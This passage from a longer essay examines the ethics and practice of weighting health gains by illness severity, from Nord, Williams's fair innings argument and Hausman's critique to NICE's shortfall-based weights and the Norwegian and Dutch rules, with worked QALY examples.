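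Nord's method does not always follow public opinion. The rule that a disabled person's year of life counts as one depends on whether that person wants to live it, and it would presumably stand even if a majority thought such lives less worth saving. Nord and colleagues also prefer to ask patients, not the public, how bad an illness is. Ubel, Richardson and Menzel (2000), in *Societal value, the person trade-off, and the dilemma of whose values*, returned to an earlier proposal for dividing the work between patients and the public in this way and found that it still left problems. A survey cannot determine which of the public's preferences express a concern for fairness and which express prejudice. Defenders of severity weights therefore also need a moral argument for them, and Hausman, in *The significance of ‘severity’*, challenges the existing ones.

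## What severity measures and which moral view supports it

Nord's value function converts a patient's health at a given time into societal value. A planner could instead apply the same curve to the future health a patient stands to lose, or to their lifetime health, but this would often change which patients the planner treats first.

### Present, future and lifetime health

Suppose Maya is 25 and Walter is 75, and both were in full health until they recently fell ill. Without their illnesses, Maya could expect 60 more years in full health and Walter 10. Maya's illness lowers her quality of life to 0.7 but doesn't shorten her life, so she can expect 42 QALYs. Walter's illness lowers his quality of life to 0.4 and will kill him in five years, so he can expect 2 QALYs.

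| Measure | Maya, 25 | Walter, 75 | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present quality of life | 0.7 | 0.4 | Walter |
| Future QALYs lost (absolute shortfall) | 18 | 8 | Maya |
| Share of future QALYs lost (proportional shortfall) | 30% | 80% | Walter |
| QALYs over the whole life | 67 | 77 | Maya |

Only the lifetime total depends on the past. If Walter had lived at 0.5 from birth until now, his total would be 39.5 and he would be worse off than Maya over their whole lives. The other three rows would stay the same.

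The choice of input also changes the size of the weights. With the logarithm as the priority function, a small gain counts 1.75 times as much for Walter as for Maya if the planner uses present quality of life. If the planner uses lifetime QALYs, a small gain counts 1.15 times as much for Maya as for Walter.

The ranking of real illnesses also depends on the measure used. Lindemark, Norheim and Johansson (2014), in *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs*, ranked eight conditions that matter for health planning in Norway. Deaf children without a cochlear implant could expect 38.5 QALYs over their lives, the fewest of any group, and patients with an acute stroke could expect 76.4, the second most. Yet the stroke patients had the larger proportional shortfall, at 60 per cent against 58. Lindemark and colleagues find this counterintuitive and prefer the lifetime measure, because children born deaf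 lack language skills all their lives if untreated. But they had no data on patients' earlier quality of life and assumed that everyone had been in full health until treatment. A 70-year-old with a stroke therefore couldn't have fewer than 70 lifetime QALYs, whatever illnesses they had already had.

Present health has a weakness as a measure of severity, because someone can feel well and be in great danger. Barra, Broqvist and colleagues (2019), in *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, give the example of a slight wound from a dog with rabies, which is almost certain to be fatal without prompt treatment. They also point out that if severity means a patient's current condition, the order of treatments can determine which ones the patient gets. Suppose a health service pays for a cheap drug at any level of severity, but for an expensive one only when patients are very ill. A patient who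 takes the expensive drug first can have both, but one who starts with the cheap drug may improve enough to lose access to the expensive one.

### Fair innings

The best-known defence of the lifetime measure is Alan Williams's *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). Williams, a British health economist, used an innings, a batter's turn in cricket, as a metaphor for a person's share of healthy life. Many people feel that everyone is entitled to a normal span of about 70 years. On this view, someone who dies at 25 is deprived of their due, whereas a person of 85 is "living on borrowed time". Williams thought length of life was only a first approximation, because its quality matters too.

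According to *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules* (Oliver, 2009), Williams took the idea from the philosopher John Harris, who had applied it only to length of life. Williams was also responding to another of Harris's concerns. Suppose a man blind since birth and a sighted man both need a liver, and there is only one. The blind man would gain fewer QALYs from the transplant because he would still be blind, so a planner who maximises QALYs gives the liver to the sighted man, and the blind man loses out a second time because of his blindness. A lifetime measure counts his past disadvantage in his favour.

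Williams estimated a fair total for men in the UK at 61 QALYs. The weight on a person's health gains, as Oliver reports it, is

weight = (61 / expected lifetime QALYs)^(1 + r),

where r is the aversion to inequality. This is the same as applying the power form of the priority function to lifetime QALYs, with γ equal to 1 + r. The 61 cancels out when a planner compares two people, so nobody's priority drops suddenly when they reach a fair innings.

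In Williams's figures for the professional classes, a 20-year-old could expect 66.0 QALYs over a lifetime and an 80-year-old 73.9. If r is zero, a QALY counts 1.12 times as much for the younger person. If γ is 10.95, the median in Robson's English survey, it counts about 3.4 times as much. Williams accepted that his argument required more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would justify. *One and done?* quotes him asking, in old age, for "self-restraint by us elderly".

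Nord (2005), in *Concerns for the worse off*, compared this approach with his own. Both give weight to present and future ill health, but only Williams counts past suffering. Nord thought this was not unreasonable, but found little ethical theory or evidence to suggest how much past suffering should count. He also distinguished two parts of Williams's argument, "equal innings" and "sufficient innings". A sufficient innings is a plausible consideration when lives are at stake, because an old person has already had many of the years that a young one would lose. But Williams also applies it to quality of life, which gives the young priority even for relief of symptoms that are not life-threatening. If a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old have equally painful hips and treatment would spare each of them one year of pain, the 30-year-old gets priority. Nord objected that this conflicts with moral intuitions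 and with official guidelines in Norway and Sweden.

Williams could accept this result, since he thought that people who had flourished for a long time should expect less. But the case for accepting it is weaker for pain than for death, because many good years do not make pain hurt less. Oliver asked 50 people, mostly postgraduate students, to choose between patients with different health histories, and found that the most common decision rule differed substantially from one choice to the next.

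In *Health, priority to the worse off, and time*, Herlitz (2018) argues for counting both past and future. In his examples, everyone is about to turn 41 and will live to 80.

| | Quality of life up to 40 | From 41 to 60 | From 61 to 80 | Lifetime QALYs | Future QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 44 | 24 |
| Jerry | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 64 | 24 |
| Sarah | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 46 | 34 |
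| Theresa | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 52 | 12 |

Oscar and Jerry have the same future, but Oscar seems worse off because of his past. Sarah will have had the worse life overall, yet Herlitz thinks raising Theresa from 0.3 to 0.4 for 20 years would be better than raising Sarah from 0.9 to 1. A planner who counted each past QALY as half a future one would agree with both judgements, because Oscar would score 34 to Jerry's 44, and Theresa 32 to Sarah's 40. Any positive weight on the past puts Oscar behind Jerry, and any weight below about 0.79 puts Theresa behind Sarah. The two cases are therefore consistent with a wide range of weights, and Nord's complaint about the lack of evidence still applies.

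### Priority or equality

A planner also needs a reason to favour the severely ill, whichever period counts. Juth, Gustavsson and Sandman (2025), in *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*, argue that this reason must be prioritarian. They define severity as how badly off an illness makes someone in terms of health, and raise three objections to basing the severity criterion on telic egalitarianism. They do not deny that equality may matter in health care for other reasons.

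Juth and colleagues argue that severity needs a reference level that does not depend on other people. If severity only meant being less healthy than others, nobody would be severely ill in a population where everyone was in equally terrible health. Telic egalitarians can reply that they never claimed equality is the only value, and that universal ill health is bad because health matters too. Juth and colleagues think this reply concedes something to prioritarians. The concession is small, however, because utilitarians also measure health on an absolute scale without giving extra weight to the worse off.

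Their more serious objection is that an egalitarian's assessment of one patient depends on the health of strangers. Suppose Derek is ill and everyone else is very healthy. If the others' health falls to his level, the inequality disappears and his illness appears less severe, though his own health hasn't changed. A patient could even improve and count as more severely ill. If one person's health rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while everyone else's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.7.

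Egalitarians can answer by distinguishing how severe an illness is from how strong a claim it gives the patient. They can agree that Derek's illness is equally bad in both situations but hold that he has a stronger claim to treatment when everyone else is healthy. The disagreement is then about separability, and egalitarians have arguments for their side, such as Temkin's asteroid case. Juth and colleagues allow equality to affect the allocation of care separately from severity, so the two sides could recommend the same treatment for Derek.

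Some egalitarian rules also avoid the problem. Williams described his argument as an expression of aversion to inequality, but his formula gives each person a weight that depends only on their own lifetime health. An egalitarian can interpret the resulting ranking, like that of any sum of concave functions, as total health minus a penalty for inequality.

The remaining objection is that egalitarianism is too complicated. Temkin considered comparing a badly off person with the average, with the best-off person or with everyone who is better off. He also considered counting only the worst off, or adding up everyone's disadvantages, with or without extra weight for the worst off. These choices give nine combinations, and some have odd results. Suppose nine people have a health level of 1 and one has 0.2, and the measure is how far the worst off fall below the average. If four of the healthy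 people drop to 0.2, the gap shrinks from 0.72 to 0.4, so the situation counts as more equal. Juth and colleagues doubt that egalitarians can say which combinations matter for severity, and think that using all of them would often give no clear answer.

An egalitarian can choose and defend one measure of inequality, such as Atkinson's, much as a prioritarian has to choose a priority function. Juth and colleagues do not say how concave that function should be, because egalitarians face a similar question about how much equality should count. Prioritarians still have fewer choices to make, but these include the hardest one, which is how concave to make the function.

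Juth and colleagues say that Nord, Johansen and the philosopher Frances Kamm support an egalitarian basis. Equality fits some of Nord's other views better than priority does. He and his 1999 co-authors did not want to penalise disabled patients who cannot reach full health, and their rule for saving lives conflicts with conditions that every prioritarian accepts. However, these views concern equal entitlement to care, which someone can believe in without thinking it bad in itself that some people are less healthy than others. They therefore offer little support for the telic egalitarianism that Juth and colleagues criticise.

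### Hausman's challenge

Hausman (2019), in *Should the more severely ill get priority?*, doubts that any of these moral views can justify priority for the severely ill. He argues that the notion of severity is unclear and clashes with the usual ways of measuring quality of life, and that arguments from equality, priority and compassion all fail. Surveys in many countries find that most people support giving the severely ill priority, and most bioethicists who have addressed the question agree. But widespread support cannot replace a justification, so Hausman challenges defenders to say which notion of severity they mean and why it deserves priority.

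Hausman's doubts about prioritarianism go back to *Is Equality (or Priority) Intrinsically Valuable?* (2014). In his example, Anne and Abby live in different countries, know nothing of each other and both have very good lives, though Anne's is slightly worse, perhaps because her flat has three rooms and Abby's has four. Only one of them can be vaccinated against polio, and the vaccine would benefit each of them by the same amount. A prioritarian must say it is better if Anne gets it. Hausman sees little reason to do more than flip a coin.

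This is a weak test, because a prioritarian would give Anne only slightly more weight. If she is at 90 and Abby at 95, a gain counts 1.06 times as much for Anne on the logarithmic function, and few people could detect that difference by intuition. A larger gap would be a better test, but then Anne would be suffering or lacking something important, and Hausman could attribute our concern to compassion. A prioritarian might reply that compassion is how we respond to people who are badly off in absolute terms.

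Hausman also answers three arguments that the philosopher Dan Brock offered for giving priority to the worse off in health care.

- **Relative improvement.** Brock noted that a benefit of a given size is a larger proportional improvement for someone in worse health, and so may matter more to them. Hausman replies that if it does matter more to them, they gain more well-being, and a utilitarian would favour them too. If it doesn't, Brock still has to explain why the proportion is important.
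- **Complaints.** Brock thought that people who are undeservedly worse off have a stronger complaint. Hausman imagines a falling tree that breaks Jack's leg, breaks Jill's leg and damages Jill's hearing. Nobody has wronged either of them, and he sees no reason why her hearing loss should put her leg ahead of Jack's.
- **Needs.** Brock appealed to the belief that urgent needs come first. Hausman replies that meeting a greater need usually brings a greater benefit. Someone who still favours the greater need when the benefits are equal is assuming the priority that Brock set out to justify.

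These replies show that Brock's arguments do not establish prioritarianism, but they do not show that it is false. Prioritarians can take it as a basic moral belief that helping the worse off matters more, just as utilitarians take it as basic that every gain matters equally.

In *Do not despair about severity—yet*, Barra, Broqvist and colleagues argue against Hausman's 2019 essay that the worse off should get priority because it is bad in itself that some people are badly off. They add that nearly every conflict of values in health care involves weights that nobody can derive from a principle, and that Hausman concentrated on QALY-based definitions, especially Nord's. *Hope or despair* (2020) responds that Barra and colleagues have no serious criticisms of Hausman and that their work further supports his view.

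Defenders have answered part of the challenge. Juth and colleagues offer a definition of severity and a moral theory that fits it. In *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, Solberg, Barra and colleagues (2023) distinguish severity from urgency, which people often confuse. A frostbitten finger may need treatment at once without being a severe condition, while the motor neurone disease ALS is very severe but not urgent. But Solberg and colleagues do not quantify severity's moral force, and Juth and colleagues leave open whether severity concerns a moment, part of a life or all of it, so a planner who accepted both accounts still wouldn't know whether to treat Maya or Walter first.

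### Patients who adapt

How badly off someone is can also depend on how well they have adapted to their illness. People with disabilities report being about as happy as other people, and patients usually rate their health higher than the public rates the same condition. But some conditions are much harder to adapt to. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, cites evidence that chronic pain has a lasting effect on well-being and that patients with depression rate their health lower than the public does. Jølstad concludes that planners who ignore adaptation underestimate how severe these conditions are relative to others.

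Whose ratings are used can make a large difference. Suppose the public rates both a mobility impairment and depression at 0.5, whereas patients rate the impairment at 0.7 and depression at 0.4. By the public's ratings, curing either for a year is equally valuable. By the patients' ratings, curing depression gains twice as many QALYs, and with the logarithm as the value function it is worth 2.6 times as much. A concave function magnifies the effect of adaptation because patients who have adapted gain less from a cure and also start from a higher level, where each gain counts for less.

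Amartya Sen objected to relying on contentment when people have had to adapt to deprivation. A cheerful poor person may still have a stronger claim to help than a rich person who is miserable without champagne. Jølstad accepts that objective circumstances matter but argues that suffering must count too, since being poor and miserable is worse than being poor and happy. In one reported case, a man with a history of depression became very cheerful after a gunshot wound to the head, despite serious memory problems. If severity depended only on how he felt, the injury might seem to have improved his health.

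Jølstad proposes assessing how easily people in general adapt to an illness, instead of how well each patient has adapted. Patients who work hard at rehabilitation would then not lose priority because of their own success. They could still lose some priority if most people with the same condition adapt well. Sen's objection would apply to the proposal if those people had merely lowered their expectations.

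### Badly off in health or badly off overall

Parfit and Adler are concerned with how well people's lives go, and health is only part of that. Suppose Grace's health is 0.4, but she has a happy family and plenty of money, and her lifetime well-being is 80. Tomas's health is 0.7, but he is poor and lonely, and his lifetime well-being is 40. With the square root as the priority function, a planner who considers only health counts a gain to Grace 1.32 times as much as the same gain to Tomas. If the planner considers well-being instead, a gain to Tomas counts 1.41 times as much as the same gain to Grace. A strict prioritarian should therefore favour Tomas when both would gain the same amount of well-being.

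Even a planner who considers only health must decide how much of it to include. Barra and colleagues note that health services usually assess the condition a treatment targets and ignore the patient's other illnesses. Jack's and Jill's broken legs are then equally severe, but Jill comes first if severity includes all of a patient's health. Treatments for side effects raise a similar problem, because a planner could assess nausea from chemotherapy as mild nausea or as part of having cancer.

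Juth and colleagues restrict severity to health because they think health care is concerned with a narrower good than a person's whole well-being. There are also practical reasons. A hospital that asked about patients' marriages and savings would intrude on their privacy and might treat them according to its staff's ideas of a good life. Health is also easier to add up over a lifetime. As Herlitz explains, analysts add 35 QALYs in the first half of a life to 20 in the second to get 55, but it is unclear whether well-being at different times adds up this way.

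A prioritarian can accept these reasons and use health as a rough guide to well-being. Health will be least reliable as a guide for people like Tomas, whose main disadvantages have nothing to do with illness, and relying on it will be unjust to them unless other institutions help them. Someone who thinks health should have priority for its own sake needs a further argument, because on Parfit's view being badly off in one part of life has no special importance.

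### How lay people describe severity

Some members of the public consider a patient's wider life as well as their health when judging severity. *It’s hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* (Stenmarck, Whitehurst and colleagues, 2024) reports on 21 open conversations about severity with 59 Norwegian adults. Some participants described severity as personal, so that a broken leg could be a catastrophe for one patient and a nuisance for another. Others wanted objective criteria, such as pain, prognosis or loss of function, that would apply equally to everyone. One participant thought an illness was less severe for a woman who could afford to pay for help, and another thought a life-threatening illness was more severe in a parent than in someone without children.

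The same person often expressed more than one of these views. The sample was not representative, since nearly half had a postgraduate degree, but the interviews show how widely people's understanding of "severity" can vary. Some of the answers would be hard to defend as grounds for priority, such as one participant's view that treatment should favour people who contribute more to society. People who tell a survey that the NHS should spend more on patients with severe conditions may therefore be supporting quite different policies.

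## Severity weights in England, Norway and the Netherlands

Since January 2022 NICE has given extra weight to medicines for severe illness in England. It defines severity as the future health that patients lose under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. This is narrower than many members of the public's idea of severity, and it leaves out past illness, which counts in Williams's fair innings argument. NICE calculates the loss in QALYs (the absolute shortfall) and as a share of the QALYs that patients would have had without the illness (the proportional shortfall), and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

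| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 95% |

Patients exactly on a cut-off get the higher weight.

### From a shortfall to a price

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of an invented group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. People of that age and sex in the general population can expect another 18.51 QALYs, or 12.69 after NICE's discount of 3.5 per cent a year. With current care, the patients can expect 6.03 QALYs, also discounted. They lose 6.66 QALYs, or 52 per cent, so their weight is 1.

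The other two rows of the table are for the same people if they had a worse illness. The last column is for a new drug that costs £80,000 more than current care and adds 2 QALYs, which is £40,000 per QALY before weighting.

| QALYs with current care | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight | Cost per weighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.03 | 6.66 | 52% | 1 | £40,000 |
| 1.50 | 11.19 | 88% | 1.2 | £33,300 |
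| 0.50 | 12.19 | 96% | 1.7 | £23,500 |

In the last row the absolute shortfall alone would give a weight of 1.2, but the proportional shortfall gives 1.7.

NICE compares the final figure with its range of £25,000 to £35,000. Its committees normally recommend a drug if its figure is below the range and they trust the estimate. Within the range, they also consider how certain the estimate is, whether QALYs miss some of the benefit, and whether the drug affects health inequalities. The further the figure is above £35,000, the stronger the case they need. The same drug at the same price is therefore too expensive for the first group, near the top of the range for the second and below the range for the third.

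NICE's threshold range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when an increase raised what the NHS will normally pay for any QALY by 17 to 25 per cent, about as much as the middle severity weight adds. The increase did not change the priority of severely ill patients relative to others, because the weights multiply whatever threshold NICE uses. Ministers have been able to set the range since 24 March 2026, under regulations that the Department of Health and Social Care describes in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025).

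The choice of comparison group also affects severity. Poorer people live shorter lives than average even without the illness, but NICE compares all patients with the general population. If an illness mostly affects poor people, the rule counts part of the harm of poverty as harm from the illness. Wailoo calls this an upward bias, though probably an acceptable one. A prioritarian might welcome it, because these patients are worse off than the illness alone would make them.

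### The Norwegian and Dutch rules

Norway's parliament adopted absolute shortfall as the measure of severity in 2016. A government-appointed group had proposed six classes the year before, with weights rising from 1 for a loss of less than 4 QALYs to 3 for a loss of 20 or more. Parliament did not set fixed weights, so decision makers have to judge how much more to pay as the loss grows.

The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall. In 2015 its National Health Care Institute, which advises the government on what basic health insurance should cover, set reference limits of €20,000 per QALY for a shortfall of 10 to 40 per cent, €50,000 for 41 to 70 per cent and €80,000 for anything higher. A QALY for patients in the highest band could therefore cost four times as much as one for patients in the lowest.

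Maya, who is 25, can expect 42 QALYs instead of 60, and Walter, who is 75, can expect 2 instead of 10. The three countries would treat them very differently.

| | Maya | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| England: loss after discounting | 7.5 QALYs (30%) | 6.5 QALYs (78%) |
| England: weight | 1 | 1 |
| Norway: loss without discounting | 18 QALYs | 8 QALYs |
| Norway: weight proposed in 2015 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Netherlands: share lost | 30% | 80% |
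| Netherlands: limit set in 2015 | €20,000 per QALY | €80,000 per QALY |

Maya ranks first under Norway's measure, and Walter ranks first under the Dutch one. England gives neither any extra weight, in Maya's case because of discounting. A year of full health lost 40 years from now counts as a quarter of a year, so her loss shrinks from 18 QALYs to 7.5. Without discounting, she would be exactly at the cut-off for the highest English weight.

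Discounting a treatment's benefits can be justified because the NHS pays for the treatment now and could have spent the money on something else. The case for discounting when measuring how severe a patient's condition is seems less clear. NICE uses a 3.5 per cent rate for severity even when a committee accepts a lower rate for the benefits. This keeps the severity measure consistent between drugs, but it also keeps the bias against losses far in the future.

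### How age affects each shortfall

Absolute shortfall favours young people because they have more future health to lose. Older people can easily lose most of their remaining health, so proportional shortfall favours them. In *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues trace both effects in past NICE decisions. Before 2022, every group that lost more than 18 QALYs had an average age below 20. The average proportional shortfall was about 55 per cent for patients under 40 and peaked soon after 60. With the quality-of-life values NICE then used, people older than about 62 had fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so they could almost never qualify on absolute shortfall, however ill they were.

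Each measure has awkward results when used alone. Suppose an 85-year-old would have 4 QALYs left without an illness but has only 0.2 with it, while a 20-year-old would have 24 and has 13. The older patient loses 3.8 QALYs, or 95 per cent, and gets a weight of 1.7. The younger one loses 11 QALYs, almost three times as many, but gets a weight of 1. Ranking by absolute shortfall would put the younger patient first, but it would give low priority to every very old patient, even those about to lose all their remaining time.

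Using whichever measure gives the higher weight protects some patients at both ends of life, but not consistently. Suppose a group of children would have 24 QALYs without their illness and 6 with it, while a middle-aged group would have 18 and 1. The children lose 18 QALYs, so their weight is 1.7. The middle-aged patients lose 17 QALYs, or 94 per cent, which is just below both cut-offs for that weight, so theirs is 1.2, even though they have far less future health than the children and lose almost as much. Someone could favour the children because they have had less life so far, but NICE does not use that reason.

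### Why the weights are not a concave function

Suppose a group of patients would have 22 QALYs without their illness and have 4 with current care. Their shortfall is 18 QALYs, so each QALY they gain from treatment counts 1.7 times. A cure would give them 18 QALYs, which count as 30.6 after weighting.

Now suppose a modest drug arrives first and adds 0.1 QALYs, which count as 0.17. If NICE recommends the drug and it becomes established practice, NICE will compare the next drug with it. The shortfall is now 17.9 QALYs, or 81 per cent, which gives a weight of 1.2. The cure then adds 17.9 QALYs, which count as 21.48. Together the two drugs count as about 21.7, although patients start and finish in the same health as before. At £25,000 per weighted QALY, the NHS could pay £765,000 per patient for the cure if it came first, but only £537,000 if it came second.

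With a concave function of health, only the starting and finishing points affect the total, so no such function can produce this result. Østerdal showed that severity weights from surveys can cause the same kind of inconsistency. NICE asks in its manual that departures from equal weighting have the support of "reason, coherence, and available evidence", and this rule does badly on coherence.

The problem is that one weight applies to the whole gain, not that the weights have steps. Income tax also has steps, but a higher rate applies only to the income above a threshold. NICE could likewise give a weight of 1.7 only to the part of a gain that reduces a shortfall above 18 QALYs, 1.2 to the part between 18 and 12, and 1 to the rest. In the example, the cure would then count as 6 × 1.2 + 12 × 1 = 19.2, whether it came all at once or in two stages. For these patients, that rule is a concave function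 with kinks at the cut-offs.

A smooth function would also remove the jumps in weight between similar patients. Under the present rule, patients who lose 12 QALYs and patients who lose 17.9 can have the same weight, while those who lose 18 can have a weight 42 per cent higher. Wailoo and colleagues mention a combination of two drugs for advanced lung cancer that would probably have received extra weight before 2022. It received none under the new rule because the proportional shortfall was just below 85 per cent.

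Value could instead be proportional to the square root of future QALYs, scaled so that a small gain has a weight of 1 for someone who has lost no QALYs. The results for the group who would otherwise have 22 QALYs are then as follows.

| Shortfall | NICE's weight | Weight on a small gain with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 11.9 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| 17.9 | 1.2 | 2.32 |
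| 18 | 1.7 | 2.35 |

Each further gain gets less weight as patients recover, and the cure counts as 25.2 in total, again regardless of the number of steps. The function also gives some extra weight to patients who currently get none, so NICE would need a flatter curve or a lower threshold to avoid spending more.

A practical advantage of wide bands is that most errors in measuring health leave the weight unchanged, although the few disputes that do change it are worth a great deal to the company. With a smooth function, every small disagreement about the measurement would change the price slightly.

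For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a different rule that is further from concavity. The threshold is £100,000 per QALY, and the weight depends on the size of the gain instead of severity, rising from 1 for 10 QALYs to 3 for 30 or more. One patient who gains 20 QALYs therefore counts as about 40, twice as much as two patients who gain 10 each. Severely ill people whom treatment can help only a little get no extra weight, and they are the patients Nord did not want to penalise. A defender can say that a large gain is still a sign of severity, because only people who have lost a lot can gain so much.

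### A rule designed to cost no more

NICE set the weights of 1.2 and 1.7, and their cut-offs, so that the average weight per decision would stay about the same as under its old rule. It did not derive them from a theory of justice or a survey. Before 2022, the old rule gave a weight of about 1.7 to drugs that added at least three months of life for patients with less than 24 months to live. In *Medical Treatments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed said the aim was to avoid raising NHS spending or displacing more care than the old rule had.

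Wailoo and colleagues tested whether this worked, using the confidential data behind 555 decisions. They calculated the weights that the 464 decisions made before the change would have received, and compared them with the weights in the 91 made under the new rule.

| | 464 earlier decisions | 91 decisions under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| Weight of 1.2 | 29.3% | 24.2% |
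| Weight of 1.7 | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Mean weight | 1.116 | 1.125 |

The difference between the means is not statistically significant. This is good evidence against the pharmaceutical industry's complaint that NICE was applying the new weights less often than planned, although four of the six researchers work for NICE and the sample was small, at 91 decisions.

However, the mean counts every decision equally, regardless of how many patients it affects. If one drug has a weight of 1.7 and another a weight of 1, the mean is 1.35 whether the first is for 50 patients and the second for 50,000 or the other way round, even though the effect on the budget would be very different. Wailoo and colleagues describe the method as a pragmatic simplification. Their result shows that NICE met its own target, but not that total spending stayed the same.

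Keeping the average constant also meant that some patients lost priority so that others could gain it. Of the 81 earlier decisions that met the old end-of-life criteria, 91 per cent would still have received some extra weight, but mostly 1.2 instead of 1.7. A quarter of the decisions that had not met those criteria would have received extra weight. Cancer charities objected to the reduced weight for end-of-life treatments. A prioritarian would see the extra weight for other patients as an improvement if those patients are as badly off as the dying, since the old rule had excluded them for not being close enough to death.

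### What the public wants

In the industry-funded Office of Health Economics survey by Hayes and colleagues, respondents gave severity more weight than NICE does at almost every level. The median weight was 1.56 for patients who lose half their future health and 1.75 for those who lose 65 to 85 per cent. NICE gives no extra weight for proportional shortfall until it reaches 85 per cent. The survey's weight was slightly below NICE's only for patients who lose 95 per cent, at 1.61 compared with 1.7.

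Adopting the survey's weights would make the rule much less selective. The average proportional shortfall in the 91 recent decisions was 64 per cent, so a typical illness would receive nearly the highest weight. If the mean weight rose from 1.12 to 1.6, NICE would have to cut its range to about £17,500 to £24,500 to keep spending unchanged. If it kept the range, the main effect would be a general increase in what the NHS pays for new drugs. This may be why the industry has an interest in the question, though that doesn't mean the survey's answers are wrong.

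NICE tried a different method in 2025. Its public dialogue, NICE Listens, recruited 30 people for four workshops between July and September, and 23 of them completed all ten hours. Participants heard from experts with opposing views and role-played a NICE committee. Many accepted from the start that severe illness should have extra weight, because people in greatest need should get more help.

Their views shifted when they learned that the NHS gets no extra money for treatments NICE recommends, and so has to cut back on other care. Many then wanted NICE to use the severity weights rarely, and only for highly effective treatments. Most opposed extra weight for drugs that briefly extend the lives of older people who are already dying. They also found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked why NICE didn't use a sliding scale.

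Some participants wanted NICE to raise its ordinary threshold instead of using weights. This was inconsistent with their worry about displacing care, because a higher threshold would displace more. A group of 23 is too small to show how common any view is, and four of the 20 who completed the final questionnaire felt they had only sometimes had enough information. The dialogue is better evidence of which reasons people find persuasive and how much their first answers can change.

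The survey and the dialogue also gave people different information about who would lose care. A person trade-off question describes both groups, so respondents know who will go without treatment. The dialogue's participants learned that NICE does not know who will lose care, and some doubted that it could make an ethical decision without knowing.

They agreed most widely that the rule should reward prevention. Suppose 100 people have a mild condition, and ten of them will later become very ill and lose 18 QALYs each. The average loss across the 100 is 1.8 QALYs, so a drug that prevents all ten cases has a weight of 1 and counts as 180 QALYs. A drug that cures the ten after they become very ill has a weight of 1.7 and counts as 306 QALYs, although it does no more good and the patients fall ill first.

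### Whose care the NHS gives up

When NICE recommends a drug, the NHS must normally fund it within three months. If the budget is fixed, the money comes from other care, and the health this care would have produced is the drug's opportunity cost. NICE asks its committees to consider the net health benefit, which is the health gained minus an estimate of the health lost elsewhere. At £25,000 per QALY, a drug that costs £80,000 displaces 3.2 QALYs, and at £35,000 it displaces about 2.3. The table shows the net benefit if the drug adds 2 QALYs.

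| Weight | Net benefit at £25,000 per QALY | Net benefit at £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.7 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

If health gains are not weighted for severity, the drug reduces the population's total health under either assumption. NICE may still recommend it, arguing that there is a moral reason to value severely ill patients' gains more highly.

But the calculation gives extra weight only to the patients who gain. The patients who lose care always have a weight of 1 because nobody knows who they are, though some of them will be severely ill too. If the lost QALYs should have an average weight of 1.07, the drug in the bottom row would do more harm than good at £25,000 per QALY. At £35,000, the average would have to be about 1.5. A concave function applies to everyone a decision affects, and applying it only to the people NICE can identify might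 mean taking care from one severely ill patient to give less to another.

The loss may also be larger than NICE's range implies. In 2015, economists at the University of York estimated that spending £10 million a year on a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY would gain 333 QALYs and displace 773, according to The Independent's *NICE is doing 'more harm than good' by offering expensive new drugs*. This means about one QALY is lost for every £13,000 spent. At that rate, the £80,000 drug displaces about 6.2 QALYs, and its patients' gains would need a weight of 3.1 to offset the loss. Karl Claxton, one of the economists, expected such approvals to increase deaths from cancer and from circulatory and respiratory diseases, which are also serious conditions.

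The York estimate is old, and it is hard to know what the NHS would otherwise have done with the money. New funding for medicines would also reduce the loss to other patients. The government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion, or 25 per cent, between 2025/26 and 2028/29, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*. But that money could have paid for other care, so spending it on medicines still has an opportunity cost.

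Higher thresholds can also benefit companies more than patients. The weights help severely ill patients only where the higher price brings them a drug they would otherwise not get. If a company would have sold a drug at £35,000 per QALY, a weight of 1.7 lets it ask for up to £59,500 with no added benefit to its patients. Participants in NICE Listens worried about this. In comments published by the University of York in 2024, Huseyin Naci, a health policy researcher at the London School of Economics, argued that a lower threshold would help the NHS negotiate better prices. The opposing argument is that if the price is too low, companies may delay or withhold drugs, or invest less in new treatments for severe illness.

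### Changes in 2026 and after

In August 2026 NICE changed how it calculates QALYs from patients' descriptions of their health. Patients answer questions about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and a value set based on the general public's judgements converts their answers into a number. The new value set is for a version of the questionnaire with five possible answers to each question instead of three. It gives most health states higher values and compresses them into a smaller range, much as Nord's societal value function does, though for reasons of measurement rather than fairness.

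As a result, extending life counts for more and improving its quality often counts for less. In NICE's consultation sample, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59 per cent for non-cancer drugs that do not extend life, such as those for migraine and eczema, although that figure comes from only 11 estimates. In a blog post for the industry's trade association, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns that patients could lose access to some drugs of this kind.

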